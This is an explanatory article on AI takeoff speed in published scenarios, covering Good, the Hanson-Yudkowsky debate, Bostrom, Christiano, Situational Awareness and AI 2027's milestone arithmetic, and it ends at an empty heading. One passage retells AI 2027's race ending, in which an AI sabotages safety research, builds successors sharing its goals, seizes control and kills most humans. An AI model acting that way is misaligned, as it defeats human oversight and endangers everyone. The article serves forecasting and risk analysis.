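# Fast and slow takeoff in published AI scenarios

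## What takeoff speed means

An AI takeoff is the period in which AI goes from roughly human-level ability at key work, above all AI research itself, to far beyond human ability. Takeoff speed is the length of that period. AI scenarios differ widely on it. AI 2027, a scenario published in April 2025, describes a takeoff of about one year, while the essay AI as Normal Technology describes decades of gradual change, on the grounds that people and institutions adopt new technology slowly. Scott Alexander, who helped write AI 2027, argues in *My Takeaways From AI 2027*, on the blog Astral Codex Ten, that a takeoff of about a year would leave no time for safety legislation or a public campaign, so the outcome would depend on a few people inside the AI companies.

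### Four separate questions

People who argue about takeoff are often answering different questions, one of which is when AI will reach some milestone. A forecast of that date is called a timeline, and it leaves open how fast things move afterwards. A forecaster can even move the date later while predicting a faster takeoff. Eli Lifland did this when he adjusted, by judgment, the output of the *AI Futures Model* (2025), a quantitative forecast he worked on at the AI Futures Project, the group behind AI 2027. He moved his median date from late 2030 to mid-2032, mostly to allow for unknown mistakes in the model. He also raised the chance that AI passes from full automation of coding to superintelligence (AI much better than the best humans at virtually every cognitive task) within one year from 26% to 30%, and within three years from 43% to 60%, mainly because the model leaves out the automation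 of hardware research and of the wider economy.

How long a takeoff lasts may still be linked to when it happens. *Short timelines and slow, continuous takeoff as the safest path to AGI* argues that a slow takeoff is more likely if artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly human-level AI) comes soon than if it comes late.

Continuity describes whether ability rises in small steps or in jumps. A continuous takeoff can still be over in a year. If some measure of ability doubles every month, it rises smoothly and is 4,096 times higher after twelve months. *Davidson On Takeoff Speeds*, on Astral Codex Ten, compares this kind of progress to the face of Mount Everest, which is continuous at every point but too steep to ski. Tom Davidson, named in the title, wrote a report on takeoff for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy. He measured takeoff as the time from AI that could readily automate 20%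 of cognitive tasks, weighted by their economic value in 2020, to AI that could automate all of them. He estimated that this would take about three years, without any jumps in ability, and that significantly superhuman AI would follow within one more year.

Some definitions mix the shape of a takeoff with its duration. *Advanced AI Possible Futures*, a set of scenarios from the Centre for Future Generations (CFG), a Brussels think tank, uses duration to decide whether a takeoff is "discontinuous". It applies the label if a developer goes from 50% automated AI research to superintelligence in less than a month.

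Large jumps seem to be rare in the history of technology. AI Impacts' *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* starts from that low base rate and then examines reasons why AGI might be an exception, such as the vast difference in success between humans and other hominids despite the small evolutionary distance between them. The usual objection to relying on the base rate appears in Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021), a written exchange between the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky and the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano. Yudkowsky grants that something is always continuous if one looks hard enough. For example, the first nuclear reactor was almost critical an hour before it went critical. But AlphaGo, the program that mastered the board game Go, added little to earlier AI techniques and still broke the trend in Go performance. Smooth progress in the underlying technology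 therefore does not guarantee smooth effects. How likely a jump in effects is depends on how AI ability turns into impact, and Yudkowsky and Christiano disagree about that.

Takeoff speed can be measured by what AI systems can do or by how much the economy changes. Alexander distinguishes the obstacles to each. Limits on AI progress, such as a shortage of computing power, delay more capable systems. Limits on automation, such as the time it takes to build a factory or pass a regulation, delay those systems' effects. If the limits on AI progress are overcome first, the result is a data center full of superintelligences in an otherwise unchanged world. The takeoff is then complete in terms of ability, though its economic effects have hardly begun.

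### The first texts

The idea that AI might improve itself rapidly goes back to the statistician I. J. Good (1966), whose paper later authors usually date to 1965. He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses all the intellectual activities of any human. Because designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design a better one, leading to an "intelligence explosion" that would leave human intelligence far behind. Good called such a machine "the last invention that man need ever make", provided it is docile enough to tell people how to control it.

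In Forethought's *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, Toby Ord restates Good's argument as a chain in which a first AI creates a second, the second creates a third, and so on. The chain doesn't specify how long each step takes. Suppose the first step takes twelve months and every later step takes half as long as the one before it, so the steps take 12, 6, 3 months and so on. Then infinitely many steps fit into 24 months. If every step takes twelve months and brings the same proportional gain, growth is exponential. If each step takes longer than the last, the process slows down. Good's argument is compatible with all three cases, and much of the later dispute is about which one holds.

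The economist Robin Hanson and Yudkowsky argued over takeoff speed in a series of 2008 blog posts, collected in *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013). "Foom" is their word for very rapid self-improvement, and by "fast" Yudkowsky meant weeks or hours. Hanson asked readers to imagine a company, UberTool, that uses its tools to improve its tools, keeps the improvements to itself, and emerges only when it can dominate most industries. He said Douglas Engelbart had come close to trying this. Engelbart proposed in 1962 to use computers to build better computer tools, and in 1968 his team demonstrated the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing. The team lost most of its funding in the early 1970s and dispersed. Hanson explained this by arguing that a tool needs thousands of small insights as well as a few big ones, and that the small ones usually come from a large community of builders and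 users.

Yudkowsky replied that such history is a poor guide, because whatever did the improving had always stayed the same. Evolution reshapes animals but seldom changes how natural selection works. Scientists accumulate knowledge and instruments, but with the same brains the first farmers had. An AI able to redesign itself would have no such fixed part, so past growth curves would not apply to it. Hanson answered that this theory was new and untested, and that it fitted the record badly, because the arrivals of humans, farming and industry changed growth rates by similar amounts, whereas Yudkowsky's account implied that the arrival of humans should have changed them far more than the other two. The Engelbart case cannot settle the disagreement, because his team improved its tools but not the minds that used them, and Yudkowsky's argument was about improving the minds.

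Hanson extrapolated from earlier transitions that the economy might come to double about once a month, but he doubted that one project would leave everyone else behind. In a later summary, quoted in *Hanson Debating Yudkowsky, Jun 2011* (2011), he called it "quite unlikely" that one AI team could go from tiny to taking over the world within a few weeks.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the subject a vocabulary in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. As AI Impacts summarizes his classes, a slow takeoff lasts decades or centuries, a moderate one months or years, and a fast one minutes to days. By these classes the one-year takeoff of AI 2027 is moderate, although almost everyone now calls it fast. Bostrom also proposed a simple ratio for the speed of an intelligence explosion:

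rate of improvement in intelligence = optimization power ÷ recalcitrance

Optimization power is the amount of skilled design effort that goes into improving the system. Recalcitrance is the system's resistance to improvement, measured by how much effort each gain requires. Once the AI supplies most of the effort itself, optimization power grows with its intelligence, and the pace of growth depends on how recalcitrance changes. If recalcitrance stays constant, intelligence grows exponentially. If it rises in step with intelligence, the two increases cancel and growth is linear. If it falls, growth is faster than exponential. Dividing optimization power by recalcitrance is a way of organizing the question, since nobody has directly measured either one.

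Christiano (2018), in *Takeoff speeds*, defined takeoff speed by economic output rather than intelligence. He calls a takeoff slow if "a complete 4 year interval in which world output doubles" comes "before the first 1 year interval in which world output doubles". Doubling in four years means growth of about 19% a year, against roughly 3% in recent decades, so even his slow takeoff would be unprecedented in economic history. He expected AI to transform the world before it reached superintelligence, though *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, on Astral Codex Ten, reports that he still gave a fast takeoff about one chance in three.

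The test is precise, but it can give odd results. The post *A “slow takeoff” might still look fast* divides the economy into a part that AI drives and the rest. The AI part can grow steadily for years while it is too small to notice, then dominate the total soon after it becomes visible, so GDP grows fast even though the technology has progressed slowly. One reply to the post calculates the boundary between slow and fast takeoff. Suppose AI is a perfect substitute for human work and its output triples every year. The economy first doubles within one year when AI goes from 100% to 300% of human output, which takes the total from 2 units to 4. In the four years before that, AI had grown from almost nothing to match human output, and human output had also grown a little, so the economy had already slightly more than doubled and the takeoff just counts as slow. If AI output grows tenfold a year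 instead, the one-year doubling begins when AI produces only an eighth of what humans do, with no four-year doubling before it, so the takeoff counts as fast.

So Christiano's test depends on whether weaker AI spreads widely enough, for long enough, to double the economy before something stronger arrives. Yudkowsky was willing to bet that it wouldn't. He expected growth to stay near 5% a year until a superintelligence abruptly ended the world. Under this test, a three-year takeoff inside a few laboratories, with little effect outside them, would count as fast, as would the catastrophe Yudkowsky expected.

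### Hardware, software and the milestones

More recent models divide AI progress into hardware and software progress. Hardware progress means more computing power, or "compute". Software progress in these models is mainly algorithmic progress, meaning better methods that get more ability from the same compute. Effective compute is the amount of compute multiplied by the efficiency of the methods, so a developer with ten times the chips and methods three times as efficient has thirty times the effective compute. Forecasters often count this growth in orders of magnitude, or factors of ten.

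A software intelligence explosion comes from better algorithms and data without more hardware. An industrial explosion is rapid growth of physical production once AI and robots build more factories, robots and chips. The distinction matters for speed because more chips require factories and power plants, while a better algorithm can run on existing machines. Alexander attributes about half of the scaling of AI since 2020 to algorithms. On that figure, if hardware stood still and algorithmic progress ran ten times faster, total progress would run five times faster. Whether algorithmic progress could speed up that much on a fixed stock of chips is disputed, because researchers need those chips for their experiments.

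To time a takeoff one also needs points at which to start and stop the clock. The AI Futures Project uses these:

| Milestone | What the AI can do |
| --- | --- |
| Automated coder | Replace an AI project's entire coding staff |
| Superhuman AI researcher | Do all AI software research and development, making human researchers obsolete |
| Superintelligent AI researcher | Exceed the project's best human researcher by twice the gap between that person and the median researcher |
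| Top-human-expert-dominating AI | Match or beat top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks |
| Superintelligence | Exceed the best humans by twice the gap between them and the median professional, at virtually all cognitive tasks |

AI 2027 starts from the superhuman coder, a somewhat more demanding milestone than the automated coder. A superhuman coder does the coding in AI research as well as the best human, but much faster and in many copies.

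The step from coder to researcher depends on what the AI Futures Project calls research taste, meaning skill at choosing research directions and experiments and at learning from the results. An automated coder runs experiments faster, but someone still has to choose the right ones. After that step, the model's runs vary widely. In some, AI goes from superhuman researcher to superintelligence within months, while in others the acceleration fades and further progress has to wait for more compute. Estimates for the later milestones are also the least certain, because a "gap" in ability has no natural unit and the forecasters describe their translation from research skill to general ability as very rough.

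Headline takeoff times can mislead if they are measured from different starting points. Davidson's forecast is about four years when measured from the point at which AI can do 20% of tasks, but one year or less when measured from 100%.

### What counts as a scenario

A scenario document describes a possible course of AI development in enough detail to show the order of events. Some are dated stories that follow a single line of events month by month or year by year, such as *AI 2027* and its predecessor, Daniel Kokotajlo's *What 2026 Looks Like* (2021). Others are forecast essays, such as Leopold Aschenbrenner's *Situational Awareness* (2024), which argue for a trajectory from trends and mechanisms and have little or no plot. In both, the author commits to a speed that readers can later check against events.

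In a set of alternative futures, speed varies from one future to the next. CFG began with nine yes-or-no conditions, such as whether AI can make AI research at least three times faster. These allow 512 combinations. The team discarded the implausible or irrelevant ones and grouped the rest into about ten types of future, which CFG does not offer as a prediction. Finally, a proposal told as a story shows a recommended policy at work in an imagined world. Its author may choose whatever pace best shows the policy working, so the story's dates are weak evidence of what the author expects.

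## Situational Awareness: a decade of research in a year

Aschenbrenner (2024) argues for a fast takeoff in *Situational Awareness*, a 165-page forecast essay. He published it in June 2024, two months after leaving OpenAI, where he had worked on how to control AI systems much smarter than people. He extends past trends to predict AGI around 2027, and by AGI he means an AI that can do the whole job of an AI researcher. He then considers a company running a hundred million of these and concludes that they would make ten years of algorithmic progress in a year or less. A reader can accept his timeline for AGI without accepting his estimate of takeoff speed, or the reverse.

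### Counting the orders of magnitude

The opening chapter, *I. From GPT-4 to AGI*, compares OpenAI's GPT-2 (2019) to a preschooler who can string together a few plausible sentences, GPT-3 (2020) to an elementary schooler, and GPT-4 (2023) to a smart high schooler who does well in exams. It then measures how much effective compute grew between GPT-2 and GPT-4, in orders of magnitude (OOMs), and considers how much more it will grow in the four years after GPT-4.

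For physical compute he uses estimates by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI trends, that OpenAI used 3,000 to 10,000 times as much compute to train GPT-4 as to train GPT-2, or about 3.5 to 4 OOMs. Training compute grew more slowly over the last decade and a half, at about 0.5 OOMs a year, and that growth came mainly from companies spending more. Algorithms improved at a similar rate. In image recognition, the compute needed to reach a given performance fell by about 0.5 OOMs a year between 2012 and 2021, and an estimate for language models is about the same but less certain. He attributes another 1 to 2 OOMs between GPT-2 and GPT-4 to better algorithms, for a total of 4.5 to 6 OOMs.

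Aschenbrenner expects another 3 to 6 OOMs in the four years to the end of 2027, with a best guess of about 5. The trends in compute and algorithms, at 0.5 OOMs a year each, would give only 4. With 2 OOMs from algorithms, reaching his best guess would take nearly 3 from compute. He calls 2 OOMs of compute very likely but 3 only plausible, since that would take a training cluster costing over $100 billion. If growth stays on trend, the fifth OOM arrives about a year later, which hardly affects his argument.

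Effective compute leaves out what he calls "unhobbling", changes that let a model use abilities it already has. For example, he estimates that getting a model to reason step by step can help as much on math problems as ten times the compute. METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, tested GPT-4 on tasks it had to do by itself. The raw model completed 5% of them, the released version 20%, and a version with better training and tools nearly 40%.

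Aschenbrenner expects large further gains from longer thinking. He estimates that GPT-4 could use only a few hundred tokens (word fragments) effectively at a time, equal to a few minutes of human thought, and that millions of tokens would equal several months. In experiments on the board game Hex, about 1.2 orders of magnitude (OOMs) of extra compute during play could replace 1 OOM of training compute. If something similar held for language models, going from minutes to months of thought might match the gain from about 3 OOMs of training compute. In his scenario, a chatbot that can also use a computer and absorb a company's documents becomes a "drop-in remote worker" who can spend weeks on a project.

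This also gives him a reason to expect sudden economic effects. Companies have to rebuild their workflows before they get much value from a chatbot, but they could put an AI to work like a new employee far more easily. If the AI employee arrives before companies have finished adapting to the weaker models, much of the economic value comes at once. Under Christiano's test, described above, a takeoff would count as fast in roughly this situation.

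Aschenbrenner sees running out of training text as the main threat to the extrapolation. Meta trained its Llama 3 model on over 15 trillion tokens, while a deduplicated crawl of the public web holds about 30 trillion, and repeating the same text soon stops helping. He thinks AI companies will probably get around this by having models generate their own training data or practice on problems, as AlphaGo did by playing millions of games against itself. But he admits there is "a very real chance things stall out".

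"Situational Awareness" also argues that if AGI doesn't come within five to ten years, it may be a long way off. Spending can't keep growing tenfold every couple of years once a cluster costs a noticeable share of GDP, chip designers can specialize their chips for AI only once, and the AI companies will already have hired most of the available talent. The essay estimates that effective compute will grow by more than 10 orders of magnitude in the 2020s and much more slowly after that, so progress toward AGI would be slow if that growth turns out not to be enough.

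### A hundred million researchers

The next chapter, *II. From AGI to Superintelligence*, starts from the observation that AI can speed up its own development by automating AI research alone, before it automates robotics or work in biology laboratories. AI research involves reading papers, thinking of questions, running experiments and interpreting the results, all of which happens on a computer.

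To estimate how many automated researchers could run in 2027, he assumes tens of millions of chips equivalent to Nvidia's A100, each costing about $1 an hour. At 2024 prices a dollar bought about 33,000 tokens from GPT-4 Turbo. If a person thinks at about 100 tokens a minute, or 6,000 an hour, the calculation with 30 million chips goes:

30 million × $1 × 33,000 tokens per dollar ≈ 1 trillion tokens an hour

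1 trillion ÷ 6,000 ≈ 170 million human-equivalents

He rounds this to 200 million and sets aside half of the chips for experiments, leaving 100 million automated researchers who work day and night. Several of the inputs are uncertain. The rate of human thought is a guess based on inner monologue, and the price is for a model that couldn't do the job. He assumes that a far better model would cost about the same per token, because prices had stayed roughly level while models improved. Even if his estimate is ten times too high, there would be 10 million automated researchers, compared with a few hundred human ones at a leading lab.

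They could also work faster than people, partly by trading copies for speed. He cites an estimate by the AI researcher Jacob Steinhardt that k³ copies of a model can be exchanged for one copy that runs k² times faster. With k = 5, that is 125 copies for one that is 25 times faster. Starting from 100 million copies at five times human speed, this leaves 800,000 at 125 times human speed, which he rounds to 1 million at 100 times. Because the exchange cuts total output by a factor of five, he puts more weight on better algorithms. Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash ran about ten times faster than the original GPT-4 had a year earlier, with similar scores on reasoning tests, and he expects the automated researchers to find such gains quickly. He ends up with 100 million researchers at 100 times human speed, each doing a year's work in under four days.

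*Situational Awareness* argues that a million times more research effort should make algorithmic progress at least ten times faster. If the gains were spread evenly, each tenfold increase in effort would have to raise the pace by only about 47% to reach that minimum. But the gains may be uneven. If the available chips limit experiments, the first tenfold increase might help a great deal and the last few not at all.

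Ten times the usual pace of 0.5 OOMs a year is 5 OOMs in a year, about the distance from GPT-2 to GPT-4. Three times the usual pace gives only 1.5. The step from GPT-2 to GPT-3, which Situational Awareness compares to going from a preschooler to an elementary schooler, took about 2 OOMs, nearly all from compute. The table includes only gains from algorithms, and new hardware would add about half an OOM a year at every pace.

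| Pace of algorithmic progress | OOMs gained in a year | Time to gain 5 OOMs | One year's gain on the school scale |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Existing trend | 0.5 | 10 years | A quarter of the step from preschooler to elementary schooler |
| Twice the trend | 1 | 5 years | Half of that step |
| Three times | 1.5 | 3 years 4 months | Three-quarters of that step |
| Ten times | 5 | 1 year | Preschooler to smart high schooler |

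A tenfold speedup would give a takeoff of roughly one year, and a threefold speedup roughly three years. Both estimates also assume that the school scale continues beyond human level, so that 5 more orders of magnitude would lift an expert researcher by as much as the previous 5 lifted a preschooler. *Situational Awareness* offers no way to measure this.

### The bottlenecks and his replies

*Situational Awareness* describes limited compute for experiments as the most important bottleneck. Researchers have to test their ideas, and a hundred million automated researchers would have no more chips for experiments than a few hundred people would.

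Aschenbrenner replies that automated researchers would use the chips at least ten times more effectively than human researchers do. Many important discoveries needed little compute. The first Transformer, the design behind current language models, was trained on eight chips in a few days. With five more orders of magnitude of effective compute, a company's training cluster could run 100,000 experiments the size of GPT-4 in a year. Every gain in training efficiency also reduces the compute that later experiments need. Colleagues at AI labs told him that avoiding bugs and running only the most informative experiments would cut the compute used on most projects by a factor of 3 to 10. Experienced researchers can also often predict a result without running the experiment, and an AI could learn to do this from the records of millions of past experiments.

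These points make some speedup likely but don't establish its size. The range of 3 to 10, which matches the threefold and tenfold rows of the table, comes from conversations, not measurements. Tenfold is more plausible if the savings multiply, for instance if better intuition and fewer bugs compound. But an improvement found in a small experiment must still work in a model many orders of magnitude larger, and checking this takes a lot of compute. Aschenbrenner suggests that companies in a hurry would check only the biggest gains.

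Aschenbrenner's friend James Bradbury raised what Aschenbrenner calls the most compelling version of the compute bottleneck objection. Tens of thousands of academics work on machine learning, yet perhaps a thousand people inside the labs produce most of the progress at the frontier, which Bradbury attributes to the academics' lack of compute. Aschenbrenner answers that most of the academics worked on other subjects, that they don't know what the labs know, and that strong academics number in the thousands at most. These differences make academia a poor test of the compute bottleneck, but they don't show that the bottleneck is weak. Aschenbrenner also mentions that Google DeepMind was rumored to have far more compute for experiments than OpenAI without being far ahead in algorithms. If the rumor is true, it is evidence that compute isn't the only thing that matters.

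Large training runs are a related problem because they take months. A company could do only one or two during the explosion, or give up 1 of its 5 OOMs to cut a three-month run to about nine days. With only one or two runs, each new model would be much more capable than the last, so capability would rise in jumps even if research progressed smoothly.

Tasks that resist automation limit how much AI can speed up a job. Even if AI did 70% of the work instantly, people doing the remaining 30% at their old speed would limit the speedup to 3.3 times. A tenfold speedup would require automating 90% of the work.

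He accepts this for the economy as a whole but says that AI research is one small part of it, which can be automated without automating jobs such as haircutting. He expects the last 10% of AI research to be difficult to automate, and he sketches a slower path to allow for it. In 2026/27, AI engineers with some blind spots speed up the work by 1.5 to 2 times. In 2027/28, AI can do more than 90% of the research, and progress is at least three times as fast as before. Full automation, a tenfold pace and superintelligence follow in 2028/29. At these rates, algorithms add about 2.5 OOMs in total over the first two years and 5 in the third.

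The distinction between AI research and the wider economy is sound, and the slower path is easier to defend than the headline forecast of AGI in 2027 and superintelligence in 2028. But the estimate that the last 10% takes a couple of years is only a guess based on the recent rate of progress. If some part of research, such as choosing what to work on, takes a decade to automate, the pace could stay near three times the trend throughout.

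**Limits to algorithmic gains.** Aschenbrenner says another 25 orders of magnitude (OOMs) of efficiency are clearly impossible, because one could then train GPT-4 with a handful of arithmetic operations. He thinks five are reasonable, since the last decade brought roughly that many and some of the biggest discoveries were very simple. Llama 3 spent as much compute on predicting the word "and" as on the answer to a hard question, which suggests plenty of waste. Perhaps his strongest argument that the gains exist is that people learn from a tiny fraction of the data AI models need. This shows that much more efficient learning is possible, but not how long researchers would need to achieve it on computers.

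One objection to the forecast of a decade of research in a year is that ideas get harder to find. As researchers use up the easy ideas, each new improvement takes more work. In one version of the objection, the automated researchers would be just enough to keep progress at its present rate. *Situational Awareness* argues that this would be a strange coincidence, because a lab might need a few thousand researchers to sustain the trend for another four years, and it would have 100 million automated ones.

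Another objection is that progress would speed up and then fizzle out, because new ideas would become harder to find faster than the AI looking for them improved. "Situational Awareness" tests this with a rough calculation. At 0.5 orders of magnitude a year, algorithms became 100 times more efficient over four years, while research effort at a leading lab grew perhaps tenfold. If a hundredfold gain in efficiency then allows a hundred times more automated research, that is more than enough to produce the next hundredfold gain, and progress keeps accelerating.

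The calculation depends on its weakest number, the tenfold growth in research effort, which Aschenbrenner says is unclear after adjusting for the quality of the researchers. He also attributes all of the progress to the researchers. But on his own trend, compute grew a hundredfold over the same four years, and the researchers used some of it for experiments. If those experiments account for part of the gains, adding researchers without adding chips would produce less progress than he assumes. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* later addressed the question with an explicit economic model.

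Aschenbrenner argues that even if progress doesn't keep accelerating, the one-time jump from hundreds of researchers to hundreds of millions could bring several orders of magnitude of algorithmic progress before diminishing returns catch up. That seems right if extra researchers remain useful at that scale, so the argument is only as strong as his reply to the objection that limited compute would hold them back.

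Given these bottlenecks, Aschenbrenner rules out an overnight intelligence explosion. He mainly expects the step from fully automated AI research to vastly superhuman AI to take about a year, possibly a few months and at most a few years. Robotics, other sciences and industry would then follow over the 2030s, with economic growth of 30% a year or more. He thinks regulation and public resistance could delay this wider transformation, and that robotics might add a few years.

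### Criticisms of the extrapolation

Kannegieter (2024), in *AI Timelines and National Security*, published by Lawfare, gives the most detailed criticism. He first criticizes Aschenbrenner's comparison of GPT-4 to a smart high schooler because it hides how different their strengths are. Teenagers can drive a car, can learn many jobs that GPT-4 couldn't do, and seldom invent court cases for a legal brief, while GPT-4 could write a grocery list in iambic pentameter. Aschenbrenner uses the comparison but concedes that it is "difficult and flawed".

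The objection is serious because the forecast depends on the school grades. The straight lines on Aschenbrenner's graphs show compute and efficiency, which are inputs. To forecast an automated researcher, he also needs to know how much ability another 5 OOMs would add, and he uses the grades to estimate this. He based the grades largely on exam results. By his own estimate, GPT-4 could think productively for only a few minutes at a time, while a high schooler can work on a project for weeks. By that measure, GPT-4 was far below the grade he gave it, and much of the forecast relies on unhobbling to close the gap.

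Kannegieter also denied that language models can reason. In July 2024 the best model solved 43% of the visual puzzles in the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC), on which people averaged 84%, and GPT-4 rarely got arithmetic right with numbers of five or more digits. The ARC result no longer supports him, because OpenAI's o3 model scored 87.5% on the original version of the test in December 2024, above the human average he cites. His argument about data has held up better. Much human expertise was never written down, and it isn't obvious how to make artificial data that match parts of the world nobody has recorded. AlphaGo could learn by playing itself because every game of Go has a clear winner, but most tasks have no equally clear measure of success.

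He notes that the essay mentions "hallucination", the tendency of models to make things up, only once. An AI researcher that builds on its own fabrications would soon be useless. Even small error rates add up. If each step is right 99% of the time and nobody catches the mistakes, a project of 100 steps comes out right about 37% of the time. Aschenbrenner's automated researchers would spend the equivalent of decades checking each other's code, which should catch many errors, though copies of one model may miss the same ones.

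Most of this criticism concerns the date of AGI. Kannegieter cites a survey in which AI researchers gave even odds of automating work like their own by 2060, and he argues that even a ten-year delay would change what governments should do. But if automated researchers arrived in 2037 instead of 2027, the calculation about a hundred million copies would still apply, and there would be more chips to run them on. The criticisms about reliability and unrecorded expertise are the ones that bear on takeoff speed, because they affect how good each copy would be.

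### Insider knowledge and the race with China

The title refers to the few hundred people, most of them in San Francisco and the AI labs, who, according to the essay, understand what is coming. Aschenbrenner counts himself among them. He says he drew on public information, his own ideas, general knowledge of the field and San Francisco gossip. An insider may well know better than an outsider how much compute a good researcher wastes, but readers can't check the private evidence. He relies on it at some of the most difficult points, including the efforts to overcome the data shortage, DeepMind's supply of compute and how much compute better experiments would save.

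According to The New Atlantis' *Gaining Situational Awareness About the Coming Artificial General Intelligence*, OpenAI fired Aschenbrenner in April 2024. He says it was for asking outside experts to comment on a safety document, which the company regarded as a leak. He then launched an AGI investment fund alongside the essay. As Kannegieter points out, the fund gives him a financial interest in persuading people, though it also stands to lose money if he is wrong.

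The essay presents AI as a race between the United States and China. Axios' summary for a general audience, *Leopold Aschenbrenner's "Situational Awareness"* (2024), includes his warnings that the United States would leak key AGI breakthroughs to the Chinese Communist Party within 12 to 24 months and that superintelligence would become the country's most important defense project. These warnings depend heavily on takeoff speed. At the existing pace of algorithmic progress, a three-month lead amounts to about 0.1 orders of magnitude. At ten times that pace, it amounts to 1.25, more than half the distance from GPT-2 to GPT-3. A small lead could then decide the outcome, whereas a rival would have time to catch up in a takeoff lasting decades.

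Aschenbrenner also expects the race to speed up events. Fear of falling behind would bring the government into AGI development by 2027 or 2028, and military competition might force countries to drop rules that hold up automated factories. His list of bottlenecks doesn't include a company or government choosing to slow down, apparently because he assumes a race. Kannegieter worries that this assumption could help bring the race about. Leaders who believe the contest will be over in three years could justify nearly anything to win, including nationalizing the labs and shutting out foreign researchers. The loss of collaboration would make the remaining technical problems harder to solve.

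## AI 2027: one year from automated coding to superintelligence

Aschenbrenner based his one-year takeoff on a single number, a tenfold speedup of algorithmic progress. The AI Futures Project's *AI 2027* reaches about the same length by splitting the takeoff into three steps, with AI speeding up research more at each step than at the one before. The project published technical supplements with the story and describes its goal as predictive accuracy, not recommendation. The story has two endings. In the "race" ending, the leading AI company keeps going despite warning signs, while in the "slowdown" ending it holds back for a few months and switches to a safer design.

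### The race ending

The leading company, the fictional OpenBrain, is three to nine months ahead of its rivals and concentrates on AI that helps with AI research. AI 2027 tracks the results with a progress multiplier, which is how many times faster algorithmic progress runs with AI help than with humans alone. In early 2026 the multiplier is 1.5, so a week of work with AI achieves as much as a week and a half without it. By January 2027 it is 3. In February Chinese spies steal OpenBrain's best model, which leaves China only a few months behind.

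In March 2027 OpenBrain has a superhuman coder and runs 200,000 copies of it, equivalent to 50,000 copies of the best human coder sped up 30 times. Algorithmic progress is only about four times as fast as it would be without AI, because people still have to decide what to try and wait for experiments to finish. In June it reaches ten times as fast, but overall AI progress is only about five times as fast as usual because compute keeps growing at its old pace. A superhuman AI researcher follows in August. By September OpenBrain is running 300,000 copies of it, each thinking about 50 times as fast as a person, and makes about a year's worth of algorithmic progress every week. It has a superintelligent AI researcher in November and superintelligence in December, nine months after the superhuman coder.

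Lifland retells the rest of the scenario in the AXRP podcast interview *Eli Lifland on AI 2027*. OpenBrain's staff find signs that the AI is sabotaging safety research, and an employee leaks them to the press. A committee of company and government officials votes to continue anyway because China is close behind. The AI then builds successors that share its own goals. An industrial explosion begins in 2028, and by 2030 the AI controls nearly everything and kills almost all humans with a bioweapon. It waits that long to be sure it can survive without people.

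A summary in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* puts superintelligence in early 2028, slightly later than the scenario does. The dates aren't meant to be precise. *AI 2027* says in its notes that the events of 2027 could plausibly unfold up to five times slower or faster, so the same path could take anywhere from two months to four years.

### The calculation behind the pace

In *Takeoff Forecast*, Kokotajlo and Lifland (2025) estimate how long each step between milestones would take. They assume that a superhuman coder exists in March 2027 and that the supply of chips stays fixed from then on. For each step, they first estimate how long the company's human researchers would take without using the new AI, then how much the AI would speed this up.

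| Milestone | Date in the race ending | Median forecast date (80% interval) | Human-only years to the next milestone | Progress multiplier |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Superhuman coder | March 2027 | March 2027 (assumed) | 4, with a 15% chance of 0 | 5 |
| Superhuman AI researcher | August 2027 | July 2027 (March 2027 to March 2028) | 19 | 25 |
| Superintelligent AI researcher | November 2027 | November 2027 (May 2027 to 2034) | 95 | 250 |
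| Superintelligence | December 2027 | April 2028 (June 2027 to after 2100) | – | 2,000 |

The multiplier rises gradually within each gap, because the AI improves along the way. Suppose it grows exponentially from a to b as the researchers cross a gap of H human-only years. The early part of the gap then goes at a times human speed and the last part at b times. Adding up the time for all the parts gives:

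years needed = H × (1 − a/b) ÷ (a × ln(b/a))

Putting the medians from the table into this formula gives the following times, which leave out the uncertainty that the forecasters simulated.

Coder to researcher: 4 × (1 − 5/25) ÷ (5 × ln 5) ≈ 0.40 years

Researcher to superintelligent researcher: 19 × (1 − 25/250) ÷ (25 × ln 10) ≈ 0.30 years

Superintelligent researcher to superintelligence: 95 × (1 − 250/2,000) ÷ (250 × ln 8) ≈ 0.16 years

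The total is a little over ten months. The simulation gives medians of 0.3, 0.3 and 0.16 years, and it shortens the first gap because there is a 15% chance that the first superhuman coder is already a superhuman researcher. But its median date for superintelligence is 13 months after the superhuman coder. Each gap has a small chance of being very long, which makes the median of the total higher than the sum of the medians.

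The forecast takeoff is so short mainly because the multiplier grows. The three gaps add up to 118 years of human-only research. By simple arithmetic, crossing them would take about 24 years if the multiplier stayed at 5, and about five years if it rose to 25 and stopped there. The one-year forecast therefore depends on AI becoming far better at research than the best humans, and on research speeding up accordingly.

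### Where the human-only years come from

For the first gap, Kokotajlo and Lifland consider what a superhuman coder might still lack. They give a 15% chance that it lacks nothing, since people are bad at guessing which skills will be hard for AI. They give a 25% chance that engineers would only need to build new training tasks, which would take people about two years, and a 30% chance that those tasks would also need much more compute, so that researchers must first find more efficient methods. The last 30% is for a scientific problem, such as learning from far less data or judging research that no automatic test can score. They guess about five years for each of the last two cases, basing the guess for scientific problems on the past decade, in which researchers overcame several similar barriers in game-playing AI.

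AI 2027 derives the second gap from the first with a rule for diminishing returns. It estimates that the field will have done about ten years of research, at the 2025 rate, by the time AI matches the company's median researcher. If people would need another five years to get from there to the best researcher, total research would grow by a factor of 1.5. The step to a superintelligent researcher is twice as large, so the total has to grow by 1.5 twice more, from 15 years to about 34, which makes the second gap about 19 years.

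This method makes the result very sensitive to the first guess. If people needed ten years instead of five to get from the median researcher to the best, total research would double from 10 to 20 years and then have to double twice more, to 80 years, making the gap 60 years instead of 19.

The third gap uses the same rule with a jump about one and a half times as large. Most of that jump is for surpassing the best professionals in a whole field, a harder standard than surpassing one company's staff. Only about a third is for extending superhuman ability from AI research to every other cognitive task. Kokotajlo and Lifland expect much of the skill to transfer. That seems optimistic for work that depends on unwritten knowledge, an objection Kannegieter also made to Aschenbrenner.

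### Where the multipliers come from

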